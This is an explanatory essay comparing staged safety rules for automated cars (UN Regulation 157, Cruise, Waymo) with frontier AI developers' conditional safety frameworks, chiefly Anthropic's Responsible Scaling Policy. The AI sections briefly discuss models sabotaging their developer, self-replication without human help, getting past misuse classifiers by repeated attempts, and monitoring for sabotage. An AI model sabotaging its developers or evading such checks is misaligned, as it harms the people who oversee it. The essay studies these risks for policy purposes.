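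The regulation sets detailed requirements for that task. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. Its sensors must have a range of at least 46 metres ahead. The system must ask the driver to take over if the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also check at least every 30 seconds for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movements, and record each time it switches on or off.

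The regulation even defines which collisions the car has to avoid when somebody cuts in. If the other driver's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is more than

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds.

The formula assumes the car takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. In situations without a specific test, the car must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

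The same braking figures show why the speed limit made sense. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs 29 metres to stop, well within the 46 metres that its sensors must cover, but at 130 km/h it needs 121 metres. A higher limit therefore required sensors with a longer range as well as more confidence.

According to meeting minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, less than three months after the original limit was adopted. Most European delegates were fairly supportive, as were China and South Korea. Switzerland objected that it was already reviewing its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the change. The forum adopted the change in June 2022, and it took effect in January 2023.

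A UN announcement reproduced by Rocking Robots says the higher limit builds on experience in various countries, but there was very little experience to build on. Honda had leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from March 2021, and Mercedes had been selling its system in Germany for about a month. Governments had no record of safe driving to rely on and relaxed this requirement mainly because of engineering arguments.

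### Why Level 3 cars sold badly

Mercedes won approval for its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in December 2021 and later raised its top speed to 95 km/h. BMW followed in March 2024 with a system that worked at up to 60 km/h, a €6,000 option on its 7 Series. By early 2026 both companies had decided to drop Level 3 from their updated models. Heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. EVMagz, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that Mercedes's reasons were high costs, technical complexity and limited demand.

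The speed limit can't explain much of this. When BMW launched at 60 km/h, the regulation had allowed 130 km/h for more than a year, and Mercedes never went above 95 km/h. The products also had their own limits. BMW's system did not work in rain, in roadworks or below about 3°C, according to BMWBlog. The United States is a rough comparison because Regulation 157 does not apply there. Mercedes sold Drive Pilot only for selected highways in California and parts of Nevada, and few if any rivals followed.

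The rule probably added to the cost, since a company has to prove much more about a car whose driver may look away. Carscoops points out that BMW avoids Level 3's slower approvals by choosing Level 2. Mercedes's replacement for Drive Pilot is also Level 2, but electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes it as offering partially automated driving from door to door. It does more of the driving than Drive Pilot did, and in harder places, while the driver is responsible for noticing every mistake.

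Designers of any staged rule should expect this side effect. If the requirements jump at the point where a human stops supervising, companies have a reason to stay just below that point and keep a nominal supervisor. The hospital agent's supplier could do the same by having a pharmacist click "approve" on every order. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) does cover advanced Level 2 systems, but it took effect more than three years after the rule for Level 3.

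### Deployment first in the United States

The federal vehicle standards did not address automated driving systems (Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar, 2020). American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a company could add an automated system to a car that already met the standards and put it on the road without federal approval. NHTSA could order a recall if it later found a safety defect. From 2021, it also required companies to report crashes involving automated systems under its Standing General Order.

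States decided who could operate automated vehicles. Arizona required little. California's requirements scaled with deployment, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. None of these permits set a maximum crash rate.

Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, held permits to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car pulled over, as its designers had intended after a side impact, and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

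California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. The state said Cruise did not at first show officials the part of the video that captured the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and another $500,000 to settle a criminal case about a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

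A limit on crash rates would not have caught this fault, because the fault appeared only after a rare sequence of events, but a design rule might have. Regulation 157 requires a car to come to a standstill after a detectable collision. That requirement does not settle whether the car may then move again, but a regulator who asked Cruise how its cars met it would have had to discuss what they do right after a collision. As with the Therac-25, nobody needed failure data to write the rule.

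The American system reacted quickly. California took the cars off the road 22 days after the crash, but the system depended on the company to tell the truth about its own crash.

### Waymo's record

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project. Waymo publishes its crash figures and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares its crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximations calculated from the published rates.

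| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |

Waymo bases its crash rates for human drivers on police reports on passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding motorways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. Finally, federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the reported injury crash rate by 0.68 to correct for them.

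That correction increases Waymo's advantage over human drivers. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The figures for the most serious crashes are less certain because they are based on only three, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. It publishes no separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied self-driving car safety, told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that this would take a billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 275 million miles would be enough only if there were no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including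 an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. A rule based on miles driven without a death would have to specify whether such a crash counts.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion by another method. The researchers read the descriptions of automated-vehicle incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the 736 crashes in the final sample. Those included 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

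The two analyses used different human baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo put the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo's baseline concentrates on the busy streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues included the wider urban area. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in its own analysis and 76% fewer in theirs. But if a car were only slightly safer than human drivers, whether it passed would depend on the choice of baseline.

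Some of Waymo's advantage has little to do with driving skill. About half of its cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in crashes that set off airbags is just as large. Neither analysis covers motorways, and Waymo's cities get little or no snow.

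Critics have also asked for a tougher comparison, with professional drivers. A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has more crashes with serious injury or death than New York's for-hire drivers. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, says this is wrong. On Waymo's own figures, the claim would be true only if professional drivers had fewer than about one such crash in 90 million miles. That would make them nearly 20 times as safe as the average driver in Waymo's cities, which is hard to believe.

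Crash rates leave out some dangerous behaviour. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin. Nobody had been hurt, so these incidents would not have raised an injury rate.

A bigger weakness is that only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to count, but couldn't say whether Cruise was safer than human drivers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is still no standard measure for comparing companies' claims. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and location. This would cost little, and NHTSA could have asked for it in 2021 without knowing what a safe crash rate was.

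### What the industry standards ask for

Crash records accumulate only after release, so developers rely on three voluntary standards to argue beforehand that a car is safe. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults in a car's electronics and software. A developer must show that a broken sensor or a bug in the brake controller is unlikely to cause harm, with more rigorous work where the harm would be worse or a driver would find it harder to regain control. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers dangers that arise without a fault, such as a working camera failing to recognise a person in an unusual costume. The developer must show that the car handles known dangerous situations and that, after a systematic search for unknown ones, the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, from 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence and checked by an independent assessor, that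 the whole vehicle is safe without a human driver. None of the standards sets a maximum crash rate, so a company can follow all three and still choose its own level of risk.

### Would waiting have cost lives?

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND published *The Enemy of Good*, the best-known argument for early deployment. They calculated road deaths under hundreds of possible futures, comparing a policy of allowing automated cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to their conclusions, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years it saved more in every combination they examined, sometimes by hundreds of thousands.

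The core of the calculation is simple. The number of lives saved in a year is

normal deaths × share of miles driven by automated cars × how much safer those cars are.

Suppose 36,000 people would die on the roads each year without automated driving, and the automated share of miles rises by two percentage points a year from the date of release. The table shows the lives saved over 20 years under four invented scenarios.

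| Scenario | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Release now; the cars stay 10% safer | 15,000 |
| Release now; the cars become 75% safer after ten years | 88,000 |
| Wait ten years and release cars that are 75% safer | 30,000 |
| Release now; a backlash ends use after five years; better cars return ten years later | 9,000 |

In the second scenario, only about 4,000 of the 88,000 lives are saved in the first ten years. Almost all the benefit comes later, because good cars replace mediocre ones that are already widespread. The case for early release therefore depends on the cars improving and people continuing to use them. Waiting is better if the cars never improve. If they do, early release is still better unless the chance of a backlash is above roughly 74%, assuming that waiting would avoid a backlash entirely.

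RAND explains that users of Kalra and Groves's model supply the pace of adoption and of safety improvements as assumptions, so the model doesn't establish how fast cars improve or how the public reacts to crashes. Testing a large number of futures shows that the conclusion holds under many versions of these assumptions, but not that the real world matches any of them.

A regulator would also struggle to apply the 10% threshold. Even for injury crashes, a company would need to drive about 160 million miles to have a good chance of confirming a 10% improvement over the human crash rates in Waymo's cities. It could hardly drive that far before release.

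#### Do the cars improve through use?

Waymo's figures are a weak test of this. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work for Waymo, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million driverless miles. The rate for the full 271.3 million miles is 0.67. The earlier rate is based on only three crashes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 1.2, so the increase may not mean that safety declined. Waymo has also moved into new areas since then.

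Teoh and colleagues found, by contrast, that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But with 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, the drop could easily be chance. They conclude only that Waymo has maintained its level of safety while its technology and territory changed.

That is valuable because expanding into harder streets could have made the record worse. But Waymo was already far safer than human drivers after only a few million miles, so its experience doesn't show that a car barely safer than human drivers will become far safer through use.

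#### Does public trust survive crashes?

Teoh and colleagues write that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. These were the Cruise collision and a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian. Yet the damage was mostly limited to those companies. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco after Cruise lost its permit, and Waymo's total driverless mileage grew from about 50 million miles at the end of 2024 to 271 million eighteen months later.

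This counts against the fear that one terrible crash would end the whole technology. It also suggests that regulators can protect trust by dealing with companies individually, which requires separate permits and records for each. But the public has so far been judging a service with 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. A fleet that was only 10% safer than human drivers would have had about 920. Nobody knows whether cities would have tolerated that many, even though their streets would have been slightly safer than before.

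The actual history matches neither of Kalra and Groves's policies exactly. American law would have allowed a mediocre car, but Waymo spent more than a decade on development before opening its driverless service to the public in 2020. Much of that restraint was Waymo's own choice, and Cruise had the same legal freedom. An advance requirement would have mattered most for a developer less cautious than Waymo.

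### The rules in late 2026

The UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026, six years after it adopted Regulation 157, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

There are two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, like the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. Both texts require a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The version for countries with prior approval is not yet in force. Governments have six months from the formal notice to object, a period that runs into early 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

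In Regulation 157, regulators could list following distances and cut-in times for traffic jams. City driving has too many situations for such a list, so the new rules instead ask the manufacturer to argue in a safety case that its system poses no unreasonable risk. These rules will probably last longer than a table of distances, but they leave more to the judgment of whoever reads the safety case. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the regulations as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

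Older rules also need revision because they assume a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs counts 92 proposed amendments to 88 existing regulations. American standards make the same assumption, which is a problem for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Each manufacturer can apply to exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025 NHTSA announced three rulemakings to adapt its standards. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would raise the exemption cap to 90,000 and require developers to prepare a safety case, the first federal duty to argue for a system's safety in advance.

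China has concentrated on Level 2. In March 2025 three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. That September the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for such systems, which would set requirements for driver monitoring and testing and was planned to take effect for new models in 2027. The draft came after Chinese companies had already sold millions of cars with driver assistance, but it covers the kind of system that European carmakers are now choosing over Level 3.

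Britain set its safety threshold before working out the details. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

Parliament chose a baseline that is stricter than the average driver but much harder to measure. Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Instead, it compares its software with a model of an attentive driver in simulated conflicts. British regulators could do the same, but they would then have to decide how quickly a careful driver notices a hazard, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

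## Conditional commitments: the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

Regulators can compare automated cars with human drivers because people crash often enough to measure a crash rate. Developers of frontier AI worry about events with no such record, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a biological weapon, or an AI system sabotaging the company that trains it. Developers did not want to wait for such events before setting rules, so in 2023 they began to publish conditional commitments.

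The developer tests new models against each capability threshold. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards listed for it are ready, the developer pauses training of more capable models or holds back a release. The hospital agent's supplier could make a similar promise today that if a version becomes able to change drug orders across the whole hospital, the supplier will not release it until an independent program can block dangerous doses.

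A conditional commitment is an advance requirement because the developer makes it before the model it covers exists, and a scaling requirement because the developer has to do almost nothing until its models become more powerful. In theory, this avoids much of Collingridge's dilemma. But the developer has to describe a danger, a test and a defence for a model nobody has built.

The frameworks barely address everyday reliability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits its policy to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A medication agent that got one dose in ten wrong would not cross any of its thresholds. But the safeguards the frameworks call for have to be reliable. If a filter stops 99.9% of independent attempts to extract dangerous help, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The frameworks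 are also the best available record of what happens when a company tries to specify safeguards years before it needs them.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, help people create dangerous weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank because it couldn't tell what models several generations away would need. But Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

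The policy also committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay releasing new ones, or do both if its safety procedures fell behind, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the AI policy research group GovAI, note that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

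Anthropic's early plan was to test its models each time their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) rose fourfold, and to keep a sixfold buffer below the danger level. A model at about one-sixth of the danger level could then grow fourfold before its next test and still reach only two-thirds of that level.

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer after 13 months. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the October 2024 revision removed it because the science of testing was too immature to justify a particular number. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. Instead, it would use the best evidence available at the time to argue that a model was still well short of a threshold.

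The same revision relaxed a premature requirement before it had blocked anything. The 2023 policy would have required ASL-3 safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups and that it would instead review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This reasoning was fair, and the revision did describe some more distant thresholds. But Anthropic activated ASL-3 two months later, and the promise would have required it to define the tests by then.

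### ASL-3 and the value of a near target

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time in May 2025. It did so because it could no longer make a good case that the model was safe, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous. The main new defence was a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also allowed exemptions only for trusted customers, paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers, and made it harder to steal the model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned.

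Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, thinks the company would not have achieved the same resistance to misuse without the ASL-3 requirement or something very like it. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy required them. Engineers then had to build them into products, keep their running costs low, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and persuade partners who sell the model to run them too. These people had different managers and other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared target.

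He is less sure that the target deserved so much effort. He calls the effect on security mixed. The policy led staff to focus on protecting model weights, which may have drawn attention from duller work that would have made the whole company harder to attack. A hospital that sets a strict limit on one kind of drug error could likewise draw attention from other safety work.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard shortly before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal weights added little to that danger. That may be right, but because the change came so late, it is hard to tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or avoiding a failure to meet the standard.

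Crossing the threshold also didn't establish how dangerous the model was. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

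### ASL-4 and "the wrong incentives"

Karnofsky describes preparing for ASL-4 very differently. Anthropic had never fully defined the level, but staff generally understood that it would require protection against government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's products severely enough to have a similar effect.

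He says this produced "the wrong incentives". Staff could gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline never came. The people evaluating the models knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models had not crossed it. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result. He is an employee defending a change he had championed, so he isn't neutral, but he is also admitting something unflattering about his employer.

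An example with invented figures shows why costly safeguards have this effect when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a company estimates the harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards at 20 units. If the safeguards cost 1 unit, they are worth adopting when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If the only safeguard is a long pause that costs 15 units, the chance has to be above 75%. The same unclear test result can therefore lead a company to adopt safeguards at ASL-3 but argue against the need for them at ASL-4. People outside the company, who would bear most of the harm, would estimate it at well above 20 units and want the pause at a lower chance of danger.

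Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate Anthropic's old ASL-4 security standard with the level below, SL4, so RAND's remark doesn't show that ASL-4 was unachievable. Karnofsky's argument about ASL-4 rests mostly on how long he thinks it would take to meet the standard and how doing so would affect the business.

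### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the company's promise to keep the risk from its own models below an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now lists separately what Anthropic plans to do regardless and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises both as of version 3.4, from July 2026.

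| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses | The same, but against well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
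| People rely on a model so heavily that it could commit irreversible sabotage | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors it | A strong argument that it won't |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Ambitious security projects, full logs of critical work, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering outsiders, employees and the model itself |

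For future models, Anthropic replaced lists of safeguards, which it had found "overly rigid", with arguments that one party must make and another must judge. This approach resembles the safety cases in the UN's rules for automated cars and has the same weakness. Anthropic warns that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks that third parties should eventually decide.

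Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it must delay until it can too. If only one rival adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know which case applies.

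Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for the weaker promises. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable." Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster by chasing a personal best than the world record. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous the company's models are, including some it uses only internally. Because a finding of high risk no longer triggers a pause, staff have less reason to avoid making one, but the finding also has fewer consequences.

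### Broken promise or honest correction?

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He reports that employees had told critics many times that the policy bound the company, and that one senior researcher scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Some people joined Anthropic or supported it on that understanding. He thinks the experiment in voluntary self-restraint is over and "only statements of intent" remain.

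His complaint is that a conditional commitment works only if others believe it, and that rivals or governments deciding whether to hold back themselves now have less reason to believe the next one. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept a bad promise just because it had made one, and he credits the company for announcing the change early instead of rewriting the policy just before a release.

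Williams and Freund first reacted similarly but became more positive. Losing the promise to pause troubled them less than it did others, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and the exception for rivals had always made the promise conditional. They think Anthropic could have faced three choices: pause and fall behind, invoke the exception and be tempted to play down the extra risk, or openly drop the promise and add something in its place. They prefer the third. They also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

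But Williams and Freund identify a subtle change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had none. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would work alike if everyone knew what everyone else was doing, but when nobody does, the starting point decides the outcome. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and assesses its own progress, and that if competition is really the problem, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

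Both assessments can be right. Karnofsky makes a good case that the ASL-4 promise was badly designed, and Mowshowitz makes a good case that it gained Anthropic trust the company had not earned. Karnofsky says he always saw the first policy as a draft and didn't expect people to treat it as binding. If so, Anthropic should have corrected them in 2023. Utah's agreement with Nolla relies on small samples, but it avoids this problem because the state, rather than Nolla, decides when the company may move to the next stage.

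### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rival clause

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and by early 2026 Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic's lead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, had two thresholds for each type of danger it tracked. A model with "High" capability needed safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needed them during development because it could do harm before any customer used it.

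OpenAI hadn't specified safeguards for the Critical level either, but its framework required it to halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had. That is stricter than simply leaving the safeguards unspecified, though it gives staff the same reason to conclude that no model has reached the threshold. The threshold was also a long way off. For AI that improves AI, it included progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months.

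OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly what it was doing, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels", with tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. In February 2025 the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and made its own adoption partly dependent on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic took much the same position a year later in version 3.0 of its framework.

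These clauses are understandable. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI has argued that governments must set the rules, not "private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But if every developer may relax its commitments when another does, the least careful one can lower the standard for all. Medical devices had a similar problem when each new product only had to match an older one. OpenAI's condition that it stay ahead of the rival limits how far the standard can fall at each step, but the standard could still fall repeatedly.

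### The research threshold in November 2026

The hardest test of version 3 so far concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Companies may then have to manage every other danger with much less time. In February 2026 Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. It reworded this in April and again in July. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold in either of two ways:

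- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of growth into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, researchers must make training methods 27 times as efficient in that year, which normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3).

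METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already found that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger. The second report, in August, put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the view that the company had not crossed the threshold as of July.

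No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive access to the company's data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study found that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Readers can't easily check either view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

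On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to state that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, the company bases this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its technical report on the new Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

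It makes sense to count expectations because a rule based only on observed results would often take effect too late. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is months old, and Anthropic admits that it has in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. The drawback is that forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders can check a measured speed-up if they get access to the data, but forecasts of unreleased models depend on the forecasters' judgment, and Anthropic has kept some of those forecasts secret. The hospital's regulator would face the same choice between counting forecasts and waiting for results if a supplier wanted to report that its next agent, not its current one, would be too powerful for the existing rules.

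#### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced some first steps and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Rojas also reports that it moved more than 100 technical staff to projects including alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that the delay could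 grow if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. For this threshold, pausing release differs from delaying pretraining in an important way. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use the model to build a better one, whereas delaying pretraining postpones the better model.

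The other step directly limits internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. The essay calls this an experiment and "a first small step" (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

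Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds 14 days almost absurdly short. He supposes that very dangerous systems might be six generations of models away. Six waits would total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, a 14-day wait sets the work back by less than five days, or about four weeks over six generations. With 90-day waits, the total would be about six months. At these hypothetical speeds, the 14-day wait would do little to slow the race. It could still be useful if evaluators spend the two weeks looking for signs of sabotage before a model helps to build its successor.

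In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China. If he is right, no safeguard that one company can adopt on its own would be enough at this threshold.

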